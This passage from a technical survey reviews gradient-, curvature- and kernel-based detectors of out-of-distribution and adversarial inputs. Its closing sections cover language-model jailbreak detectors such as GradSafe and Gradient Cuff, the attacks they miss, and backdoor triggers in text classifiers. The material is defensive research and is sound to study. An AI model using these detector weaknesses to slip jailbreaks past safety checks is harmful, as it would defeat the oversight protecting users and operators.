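where M is the number of training examples and ε is the spread assumed for the weights before training. With M = 5,000 and ε = 1, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps about 1% of its contribution, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.000001 keeps 99%.

In SCOD's largest CIFAR-10 test, the network has about seven million weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have 48 trillion entries. SCOD multiplies each training example's contribution to this matrix by two random matrices and adds the much smaller products to a running total, called a sketch. This takes only one pass through the data and avoids building the full matrix. SCOD then recovers the k leading eigenvectors from the sketch (k = 12 in this test). It treats every other direction as not covered by the training data, which can only raise the score.

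Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on three regression tasks and three classification tasks. In the table, "plain output" means the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the classifiers and a constant for the regression networks, because those networks output no uncertainty estimate.

| AUROC | Plain output | Five separately trained networks | SCOD | SCOD, last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
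| Wine quality (red, then white) | 0.500 | 0.870 | 0.966 | 0.963 |
| Rotation angle of a digit | 0.500 | 0.788 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| Aircraft position on a runway | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes | 0.922 | not tested | 0.908 | 0.932 |

SCOD is most useful in regression, where the network gives no confidence score to use instead. The aircraft network had been trained on camera images from clear mornings, and SCOD detected images from cloudy or later conditions almost perfectly. In a separate test on images from a whole clear day, it also detected those on which the network made large errors. In classification, its best gain over entropy is 0.013. On CIFAR-10, the full version did worse than entropy and took 141 milliseconds per image, compared with 57 for the last-layers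 version and 11 for the network's output alone.

The formula may partly explain the small gains in classification. Every share lies between 0 and 1, so with ε = 1 the score cannot exceed the Fisher trace, which contains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ. In a two-class problem, an input with a logit difference of 6 needs a Jacobian about ten times as long as that of an input with equal logits to reach the same Fisher trace. SCOD can therefore miss an input that the network classifies confidently, even if its gradient points in an entirely new direction. In regression with a fixed noise level, this factor is constant, so the problem does not arise.

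The choice of layers matters too. The CIFAR-10 network had trained on all ten classes, but the sketch used only five. The last linear layer alone worked best when the other five classes served as OOD data, but including some earlier layers worked better for SVHN and TinyImageNet. With a fixed sketch size, adding layers also makes the approximation worse.

### More directions in the same memory

Storing k directions takes k numbers for every weight in the network, so memory limits how much of the training data's influence a detector can remove. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, reduce this cost. Their score is

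‖J_w(x)‖² − ‖J_w(x)U‖²

where the columns of U are the k leading eigenvectors of the training curvature. It removes each of these directions completely instead of shrinking it according to its eigenvalue. Sharma and colleagues had found that SCOD's accuracy hardly depended on ε, which suggests that the exact shrinkage matters little. The new score also uses the logit Jacobian at x, so a confident prediction doesn't automatically lower it.

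The Lanczos algorithm finds the leading directions by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the curvature matrix, each time removing the overlap with the previous two vectors. The vectors would stay perpendicular in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors prevent this. The usual fix keeps all the vectors in memory so that each new one can be made perpendicular to every earlier one. Miani and colleagues instead compress each vector as soon as the algorithm produces it. They flip the signs of random entries, apply a Fourier transform and keep s entries at random. Compression roughly preserves the angles between vectors, and they prove that making the compressed vectors perpendicular at the end gives nearly the same score.

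For a CIFAR-10 network with 272,378 weights, storing three uncompressed directions takes about 817,000 numbers. With s = 10,000, the same space holds 81 compressed directions. Compression adds error, but the benefit of removing many more directions usually outweighs it. The next table gives the AUROC when each method has room for three numbers per weight, except the diagonal method, which needs less.

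| Training data, OOD data | Sketched Lanczos | SCOD | Three separately trained networks | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Faces (CelebA), food | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Sketched Lanczos matches or beats SCOD in the first four rows, but some of these results are weak in absolute terms. Its score barely beats guessing against CIFAR-100. In Lee and AlRegib's experiments, which used a different network, confidence alone reached 0.883 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Miani and colleagues left out the largest-logit baseline because it doesn't suit CelebA, where one face can have several labels.

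In the last row, the order is reversed, and a larger memory budget raised the AUROC only to 0.28. Gradient size is a likely cause. This small network's tanh units flatten out when their input is large. Pictures of clothes have many more bright pixels than digits, so they may saturate these units and shrink the gradient. A short gradient leaves only a small remainder, even if its direction is new. The diagonal Laplace method scores each weight separately and assigns the most uncertainty to weights that never affected a training prediction. In MNIST, these include the weights attached to border pixels that are always black, and clothes often reach the border.

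### How easily any label would fit

Predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML), the method behind the regret score, comes closer to measuring contradiction. It refits the model with each possible label for the input and takes the probability that each refitted model gives its own label. The regret is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. Dividing each probability by the sum gives pNML's prediction. Whichever label is true, the loss of this prediction exceeds that of the model refitted with the true label by exactly the regret. In kernel terms, regret is high where the model can fit contradictory labels with little added complexity, as at x = 3 in the earlier example.

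Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, actually did the refitting. For each CIFAR-10 test image and each of the ten labels, they trained the last layers for ten more passes through the data, processing about five million training images per test image. The regret separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN much better than a score based on the two highest probabilities, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two data sets' score distributions of 2.95, compared with 0.70 for the simpler score. Average regret also rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when they trained a network with a fifth of the labels assigned at random.

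The last-layer formula from 2021 avoids the refitting. Let the rows of Φ be the training feature vectors. For a new feature vector h, compute

v = hᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹h and a = v / (1 + v)

In ordinary linear regression, v is the variance of the prediction at h, measured in units of the noise variance. It is small if the training features extend far in the direction of h and large if they hardly extend there at all. To fit label i perfectly, the model would have to raise log p_i to zero. Bibas and colleagues replace the usual loss with a squared error, for which a known update rule raises the logit of label i by a share a of this gap, −a log p_i. The refitted probability is then

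p_i^(1−a) / (p_i^(1−a) + 1 − p_i)

and the regret is the logarithm of the sum of these values over all labels. For two classes, it behaves as follows:

| Share a | Prediction 0.5, 0.5 | Prediction 0.99, 0.01 | Second class at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.264 | 0.322 | 0.183 |

Regret rises with a in every column, so it responds to novelty. It can still be low where there were no training data, as in two corners of the Iris plot. At a = 0.5, the refit closes half the gap for the rejected class. If that class started with a probability of one in a million, closing half the gap raises it only to one in a thousand, and the sum stays close to 1. Moving away from the decision boundary widens the gap, which can outweigh the increase in a.

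The advantage eventually disappears, however. Suppose a typical training point has v = 0.02 and a logit difference of 4 between the classes, with no bias. At 5 times that point's distance from the origin, v is 0.5 and the difference is 20, so the refit gives the rejected class a probability of only about two in a million. At 500 times the original distance, v is 5,000 and the difference is 2,000, but a is so close to 1 that the refitted probability is 0.40. Regret is high again, unlike the curvature measures, which keep falling as confidence grows.

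In practice Bibas and colleagues rule out such distances by rescaling all feature vectors to length 1 before computing a. They had found that OOD images had shorter feature vectors, which would have given them lower regret. Rescaling also guards against the opposite pattern, which Müller and Hein reported. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Training data, OOD data, network | Confidence | Regret |
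|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN, DenseNet | 0.899 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN, ResNet-34 | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100, resized TinyImageNet, DenseNet | 0.716 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-100, resized TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.771 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100, random noise, DenseNet | 0.306 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100, random noise, ResNet-34 | 0.450 | 0.865 |

These gains over confidence are much larger than SCOD's, and the method needs only one pass through the training data and one matrix inverse. The direction of the feature vector evidently carries information that the probabilities lack. One reason is that the training features often fill only part of the available space. In the DenseNet trained on SVHN, the eigenvalues of the feature matrix fell by a factor of about 1,000 after the first 50 or so, so a feature vector outside those directions has a large v. But the gain varies a lot between networks, and the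 tables omit the harder comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for networks trained on either.

### Reconstructing features with a kernel

Principal component analysis (PCA) also splits a vector into a covered part and a leftover part. It finds the q directions in which the training features vary most, projects a new feature vector onto them and measures the reconstruction error. Kernel PCA does the same after mapping the features nonlinearly. r(x) is the squared distance from the mapped input to the span of the mapped training inputs. Kernel PCA's squared error is the same quantity, except that kernel PCA first subtracts the training average and then projects onto only the q leading directions instead of the whole span.

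Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this to last-layer features. Their kernel rescales each feature vector to length 1, then applies a Gaussian, exp(−γd²), to the distance d between two rescaled vectors. An exact calculation on ImageNet would need a kernel matrix with 1.6 trillion entries, so they tried two approximations. One approximates the kernel using products of 4,096 random cosine functions. The other, the Nyström method, describes each input by its similarity to 2,048 selected training images, called landmarks.

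The results below are for a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, averaged over the same four OOD data sets as in the GradNorm experiments.

| Kernel and approximation | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 84.41% | 0.575 |
| Rescaling to length 1 only | 58.40% | 0.839 |
| Gaussian only, random cosines | 94.88% | 0.506 |
| Rescaling and Gaussian, random cosines | 48.60% | 0.875 |
| Rescaling and Gaussian, uniformly chosen landmarks | 49.94% | 0.872 |
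| Rescaling and Gaussian, highest-energy landmarks | 58.23% | 0.838 |
| Rescaling and Gaussian, lowest-energy landmarks | 38.15% | 0.910 |

Rescaling the features makes the largest difference. PCA subtracts the average training feature vector from each input's feature vector, and Fang and colleagues argue that this misplaces OOD features whose typical length differs from that of training features. The Gaussian kernel helps further, but only after rescaling.

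The last three rows use the same kernel, so the range from 0.838 to 0.910 is due entirely to the choice of landmarks. The best landmarks are the training images with the lowest energy scores, on which the network is least confident. Familiar but difficult images tend to have large reconstruction errors, and a threshold that accepts them also accepts many OOD images. Placing landmarks among the difficult images lowers their errors and allows a stricter threshold. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using the network's confidence to choose landmarks, not from the kernel itself.

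The results also depend on γ and on how much of the variance the retained directions explain. If γ is too large, every pair of different images has a similarity near zero, and if it is too small, the method behaves like ordinary PCA. The Nyström version was more sensitive to γ than the random-cosine version. It worked best when the retained directions explained over 99% of the variance, while the random-cosine version worked best with a lower share. Fang and colleagues measured these effects on the OOD benchmark itself, so their results give little guidance to someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like.

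The approximations take much less time and storage than searching for the nearest training image. The search took about 16 milliseconds per input and 20 gigabytes of storage, while the Nyström version took 0.2 milliseconds and 83 megabytes. The Nyström version also had a higher AUROC, 0.910, against 0.850 for the search and 0.862 for the energy score. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, its advantage over the energy score shrank to 0.889 against 0.879, and the version with random cosines fell to 0.873. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) likewise found that the best family of detectors depends on the network's learned features.

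### Distance from the features of noise

A final method needs no stored training data. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that in many trained networks, the features of OOD images gather around one point. The method estimates this point, h*, by averaging the features of random noise images. The score, FSSD, is the distance ‖h(x) − h*‖, and a small distance counts as evidence that x is OOD.

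The tangent kernel explains why this might work. Before training, all images have similar features. During gradient descent, the features at x move at the rate

dh(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ(x, x_m) ∂L/∂h(x_m)

where L is the training loss and Θ(x, x_m) is the tangent kernel for the features, evaluated at x and the training example x_m. Each training example pulls on the features at x in proportion to its similarity to x. An input unlike all of them hardly moves, and noise images mark roughly where everything started. In a LeNet trained on MNIST, the features of digits did move away faster than those of clothing images.

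In a network trained on celebrity faces, images without faces lay closest to h*, followed by blurred or poor-quality faces and then clear faces. On two large face data sets, FSSD improved AUROC by about 5% over the other methods tested. These results depend on some knowledge of the anomalies, though. FSSD combines distances from several layers, and the team chose the weights using 1,000 images from each pair of familiar and OOD data sets. They used the same images to tune a small change made to each input before scoring.

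Unlike r(x), FSSD adds up the pulls of the training examples, so it resembles the size of the prediction g(x) more than the variance. Pulls in opposite directions can cancel. With the earlier Gaussian kernel and training points at −0.5 and 0.5 with targets −1 and 1, g(0) = 0, the same value g approaches far from the data. Yet r(0) is only 0.03, because both training points are close. A familiar image between two classes could likewise stay near h* and trigger a false alarm. The uncertainty about feature size also applies to FSSD. If noise produces features close to zero, FSSD is almost the feature norm, and it would tend to rank photographs the wrong way round in many of the ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested.

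## Can these measures catch inputs made to deceive the model?

An adversarial example usually looks ordinary to a person, but the network's function may behave unusually around it. Many attacks move an input just past the nearest decision boundary, where small changes to the input have large effects on the output. A detector that relies on these effects might fail, since an attacker can also move the input further past the boundary.

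### Just past the decision boundary

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connect the input Jacobian to the distance an attack has to cover. If the logits were linear around an input with predicted class a, its distance to the boundary with class b would be

|z_a − z_b| / ‖∇z_a − ∇z_b‖

The boundary is close if the two logits are nearly equal or if their difference changes quickly with the input. Under the same approximation, the distance to the nearest boundary is at least the gap between the two largest logits divided by √2‖J_x‖. If the gap is 4 and the Jacobian norm is 2, an attack has to move the input by at least 1.41.

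A successful attack changes the logits a lot over a short distance, so the Jacobian must be large somewhere between the original and the altered input. This doesn't prove that it is large at the altered input itself, so Jakubovitz and Giryes measured it there. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly takes the shortest step to the boundary according to the linear approximation. These are the average Jacobian norms on MNIST:

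| Training method | Original images | DeepFool images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 | 34% |
| Adversarial examples added | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 0.0315 | 0.0550 | 75% |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 | 81% |

In the ordinary network, the Jacobian norm was on average a third higher at the altered images than at the originals. Adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data almost removed the difference, so a detector based on the norm could stop working after someone makes the network more robust in this way. The penalty lowered the norm for both kinds of image, but more for the originals, so the relative difference grew. These averages don't show how many individual images a threshold would catch.

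An attack that moves the input further past the decision boundary can escape a detector that rejects high slopes, as the earlier network with two hidden units shows. At the familiar input 0.8, the network's confidence in class B was 0.917 and the slope of that probability was 0.23. At −0.05, the network predicts class A with confidence 0.54, and the slope rises to 0.75, so the detector could catch an attack that stops there. At −0.8, confidence in class A reaches 0.917 and the slope returns to 0.23, so the detector would miss the attack. The slope of the logit difference is 3 at all three inputs, so a detector based on that slope would catch neither attack.

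Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) report a case of this failure in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. One of their attacks, BIM-b, always takes 50 steps, even if the prediction changes sooner. They tested an uncertainty score based on how much the predictions vary when random units are switched off. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used this score and was trained on a simpler attack had an AUROC of only 0.027 on BIM-b, so it almost always rated unattacked images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacked images were so far past the decision boundary that switching off units hardly changed the prediction.

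### The Fisher form

The measure that detected photographs with an inverted green channel, in the section on curvature, is called the Fisher form. It is the Fisher information along one direction v in weight space:

vᵀF(x)v = Σ_k (v·∇_w p_k)(v·∇_w log p_k)

Each factor is the rate at which a probability or its logarithm changes as the weights move along v. One can estimate it without building F by moving the weights slightly along v, rerunning the network and comparing the outputs. For a small step ε, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ε² times the Fisher form.

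The choice of v matters. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, used the gradient of log p for the predicted class. In 2020, Martin and Elster used the direction that most quickly lowers the entropy of the prediction. With two classes, we can write both scores in terms of the confidence p and the gradient g of the logit difference with respect to the weights. The Fisher information is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, so the 2019 score is p(1 − p)³‖g‖⁴ and the 2020 score is

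(log(p / (1 − p)))² p³(1 − p)³ ‖g‖⁴

For a gradient of length 1, the scores are:

| Confidence | Fisher trace | 2019 direction | 2020 direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0094 | 0.0081 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.0035 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

The 2020 score is zero on the decision boundary because entropy is at its maximum there and has no slope. The score peaks at a confidence of about 0.77. An adversarial example that stops just past the boundary could therefore score lower than an ordinary input with a confidence of 0.9, unless its gradient is much longer. The 2019 direction avoids this problem, but its score falls very quickly as confidence rises. With two classes, rescaling the 2019 direction to length 1 makes the score equal to the Fisher trace.

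Martin and Elster tested the 2020 version on unusual inputs rather than adversarial ones. In one test, they trained a network on credit card transactions whose main feature lay below a threshold, then tried to detect transactions above it. The 2020 version had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.63 for entropy, and five separately trained networks did equally well.

The adversarial tests come from the 2019 work. The attack took ten steps for each image:

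| Data | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | AUROC, Fisher trace | AUROC, Fisher form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Fruits-360 (photographs of fruit) | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The trace did slightly better than the Fisher form on all three data sets, so choosing a direction didn't help here. Detection was worst where the attack was most effective. This may be because the attack pushed CIFAR-10 images further past the boundary, but the networks and attack strengths also differed across data sets. Martin and Elster give no AUROC for confidence on these images, so the results don't show whether curvature added anything beyond confidence.

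### Counting dimensions from the neighbours

Ma and colleagues looked instead at how an input's neighbours are arranged. In m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^m. If 10 neighbours lie within distance 1 of an input and 40 lie within distance 2, the local intrinsic dimension is about 2. For the distances r_1 to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

−1 / ((1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k))

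This gives 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away.

Ma and colleagues expected higher values for adversarial examples because natural images vary in relatively few ways, whereas an attack can change every pixel independently and move an image off the surface on which natural images lie. The image's neighbours may then come from several classes. In density models, an unusually low dimension was the warning sign, but that measure depends on the directions in which a generative model's samples can vary, while this one depends on distances between activations.

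The detector computes a dimension at every layer, comparing each input with 100 ordinary training images. A logistic regression then learns to combine these numbers from labelled examples of ordinary, noisy and adversarial images. It therefore relies on known attacks. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-10, along with that of a detector combining feature density and dropout uncertainty:

| Attack | Dimension, trained on same attack | Dimension, trained on one-step attack | Density and uncertainty, trained on same attack |
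|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.704 |
| Steps until the label changes | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.813 |
| 50 steps (BIM-b) | 0.998 | 0.916 | 0.989 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| Search for the smallest change | 0.989 | 0.933 | 0.938 |

The dimension detector transferred well from the one-step attack to the others, including BIM-b, on which the uncertainty score had failed. However, the difference in dimension was clearest at the softmax layer, where the activations are the predicted probabilities, so part of the signal may again come from confidence.

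Good results on one version of an attack didn't carry over to stronger versions. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained the detector on the same attack settings they used to test it, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 still fell from 0.991 to 0.829 as the attack moved images deeper into the wrong class.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Detectors that did well on fixed attacks have often lost much of their accuracy against attacks designed to evade them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to recognise implausible claims about a detector before anyone finds such an attack.

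Suppose an attacker can move an input x by a distance of at most ε. A detector is robust at x if it accepts x with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within ε of x. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2 and never rejects an input.

The classifier receives x̂, an altered version of the input x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input. The search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any input that the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector must have given it the correct label.

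For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with a class A example at 0 and a class B example at 10. A detector accepts only points within 1 of either example. It is robust at both examples for changes of up to 8. If an attacker moves the input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from 0 to 8, where the only accepted points lie between 0 and 1, and correctly answers A.

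The search is usually infeasible for a deep network, so the construction doesn't provide a practical classifier, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not computation, seems to limit current robust classifiers. If so, a very robust detector should surprise us as much as a classifier that is equally robust at half the distance. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 gives an inefficient robust detector at ε.

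Tramèr applies this to published results by adding up a detector's error rates and subtracting the total from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of ordinary images, wrongly rejected 20% and missed 19% of adversarial ones, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56% for changes of up to 4 in Euclidean distance. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10% at a distance of 2. On MNIST, the detector of Ma and colleagues had an implied robust accuracy of at least 99% at a distance of 4.2, compared with 72% for the best classifier at 2.1.

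Tramèr examined 14 detection methods and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then available. It is much more likely that the tests missed stronger attacks than that these simple detectors solved a major open problem, since most tests used only fixed attacks. His comparison treats the results as claims about the worst possible attack, but some researchers intended to claim less. Ma and colleagues, for instance, presented their detector as a proof of concept.

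Results for methods with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem's prediction that a model can withstand changes about twice as large if it can reject inputs. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. However, the option to reject didn't remove the underlying difficulty.

### Gradients and jailbreaks

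A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model comply with a request that its safety training would normally lead it to refuse. Tramèr's theorem doesn't directly limit jailbreak detection, because a jailbreak need not be close to an ordinary prompt. But a detector can succeed because it has seen examples of harmful prompts, which is unrelated to complexity.

The GradSafe detector (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses very few such examples. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Xie and colleagues expected harmful prompts to produce similar gradients in some parts of the model, because complying with any of them conflicts with safety training.

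They find these parts using two harmful and two harmless prompts. They first split the weight matrices of a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 into about 2.5 million rows and columns. For each one, they use the average of the two harmful prompts' gradients as a reference and compute the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and this reference. They keep the roughly 200,000 rows and columns where the harmful prompts' average similarity exceeds the harmless prompts' by more than 1. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the harmless prompts' gradients must on average point away from the reference in these rows and columns. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference across the same rows and columns.

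GradNorm and related detectors measure the size of a gradient, but GradSafe uses only its direction. GradSafe compares that direction with gradients from known harmful prompts to find a resemblance, whereas the tangent kernel detectors measure the part of a gradient that ordinary training examples do not cover.

Xie and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of harmful prompts in the test, which is 0.44 for XSTest.

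| Detector | ToxicChat (real user prompts) | XSTest (harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 trained as a detector | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |

GradSafe beat Llama Guard, which was trained on about 10,000 labelled examples. This supports Igoe and colleagues' suggestion that gradients may contain useful information beyond their size. Asking GPT-4 whether a prompt was safe worked slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.921 against 0.900, but worse on ToxicChat, with 0.604 against 0.707.

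Results on deliberate attacks were much less consistent. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GradSafe on four collections of jailbreaks. It detected 91%, 41%, 98% and 0% of them, while correctly accepting 99% of ordinary prompts. Two harmful examples evidently don't represent every kind of attack, and a good average on harmful requests gives little assurance that GradSafe will detect prompts optimised to succeed.

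Gradient Cuff, which Hu, Chen and Ho proposed in 2024, comes closer to a pure sensitivity measure. It samples several answers to a prompt and defines the refusal loss as the share that are not refusals. If the model refuses most of the time, the detector rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient norm of the refusal loss by making small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. It treats a large norm as evidence of a jailbreak.

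The reasoning resembles that for adversarial images, except that the boundary is between compliance and refusal rather than between two classes. Suppose a model complies with a jailbreak in nine of ten samples, but in only five of ten after a small change. The refusal loss has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, which suggests a steep slope. For an ordinary request, the model might comply all ten times both before and after the change.

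Gradient Cuff can set its threshold using harmless prompts, without examples of jailbreaks. But it relies on the model's safety training to produce refusals. If a jailbreak works so reliably that neither the original prompt nor any altered copy is refused, the estimated gradient is zero. The same weakness appears when an attack pushes an image deep into the wrong class. The method also takes a lot of computation. For example, generating ten answers for a prompt and ten for each of ten altered copies would require 110 answers.

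### Triggers hidden in text

In text, a backdoor's trigger may be a single word that determines the output regardless of the rest of the sentence. One way to look for such a word is to examine the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token (a word or piece of a word). Another is to compute the gradient with respect to each token's representation, which measures how sensitive the output is to that token.

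Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2026), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, found that the trigger dominated both attention and gradients in text classifiers with backdoors. Their defence combines the two into an anomaly score for each token in an input, and it reduced the success rate of several backdoor attacks compared with existing defences. The score compares tokens within one input, so a large overall gradient does not by itself make any one token stand out. Ordinary text could cause false alarms when a single word decides the answer, such as "terrible" in a short film review.

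Zhou and colleagues also detect backdoors, with an average accuracy of 91.96%, but they train a classifier on inputs that contain the trigger. A defender with such examples already knows which inputs activate the backdoor. Their result shows that triggers change the model's activations in recognisable ways, but it does not show that a detector could find an unknown trigger by its complexity.

### Activation strength and layer entropy

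The norm of a language model's hidden states is the closest equivalent of the feature norm in image classifiers. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, averaged this norm at each layer and token position for jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. The averages were broadly similar but differed slightly at particular layers and positions, so a single threshold on the norm probably wouldn't separate the two kinds of prompt.

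Their actual detector uses much more information. It compresses the activations for each prompt into 20 numbers and trains a classifier on labelled jailbreaks. They ran this classifier at each layer of a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training, and skipped the layers it classified as likely to be processing a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent output as a success, and left the answers to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts intact.

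Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler measure, the number of units in each selected layer whose activation exceeds a threshold. A classifier trained on these counts from half the layers detected 98–100% of the jailbreaks in each of the four collections for Llama 2, and 88–100% for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The counts measure how widely an input activates the network, so they are a kind of complexity measure. But the classifier learned which patterns indicate a jailbreak from 400 examples in the same four collections. All the ordinary prompts came from a single data set, so the classifier could also have learned differences in writing style.

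*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) used entropy instead and trained no classifier. It applied the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer's hidden states to get a rough prediction of the next token at each position in the prompt, then computed the entropy of each prediction. Average entropy proved unreliable. In one comparison of harmful and ordinary prompts, its AUROC was 0.889 on Qwen3 but only 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma.

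The change in entropy over the prompt worked better. The best score tested on Llama and Qwen3 is the share of steps between consecutive tokens at which entropy moves in a chosen direction. For example, if the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps are downward, so the score for a downward trend is 0.75. Harmful prompts had more downward steps in Llama and Qwen3 but more upward steps in Gemma. Choosing the direction therefore requires some known harmful prompts, even though the score itself involves no training.

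| Average AUROC | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The harmless prompts in the last column often had a stronger trend than the harmful ones, so the detector would flag them first. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score depends on how a prompt is written rather than whether its content is harmful. Prompt length and topic might produce a similar trend, but Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with detectors based on these simpler properties to future work.

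## How do they compare with simpler detectors of distribution shift?

Few studies compare jailbreak detectors with simple alternatives, but researchers have tested dozens of distribution-shift detectors on the same networks and images. In those tests, the best complexity scores do about as well as the best simple detectors, and no detector of either kind does well on every network.

### The simple detectors

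Confidence is the usual baseline. The energy score, log Σ_k exp(z_k), also uses only the logits, but it keeps their overall level, which the softmax removes. Logits of (5, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 5) both give a confidence of 0.987, but their energy scores are 5.01 and 10.01, so the second input is rated more familiar by the energy score.

The Mahalanobis distance needs the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Its score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

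(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation according to the features' usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 400 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance from the mean of all the training features, calculated with a separate covariance matrix.

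The nearest-neighbour detector requires no assumptions about the shape of the classes. It rescales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures how far the new input's vector lies from those of the closest training examples.

ReAct caps every feature at a threshold before computing the logits and, usually, the energy score. With a threshold of 1, the features (0.5, 0.8, 6) become (0.5, 0.8, 1). The cap is meant to limit the few extreme activations that unfamiliar images sometimes produce, which make the network overconfident. GradNorm, by contrast, scores an input as more familiar when it produces these large activations.

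### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods under common conditions. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. For each of the first three, they trained an 18-layer ResNet three times, and for ImageNet-1K they used a public 50-layer ResNet. If a detector had adjustable settings, they chose them using separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test.

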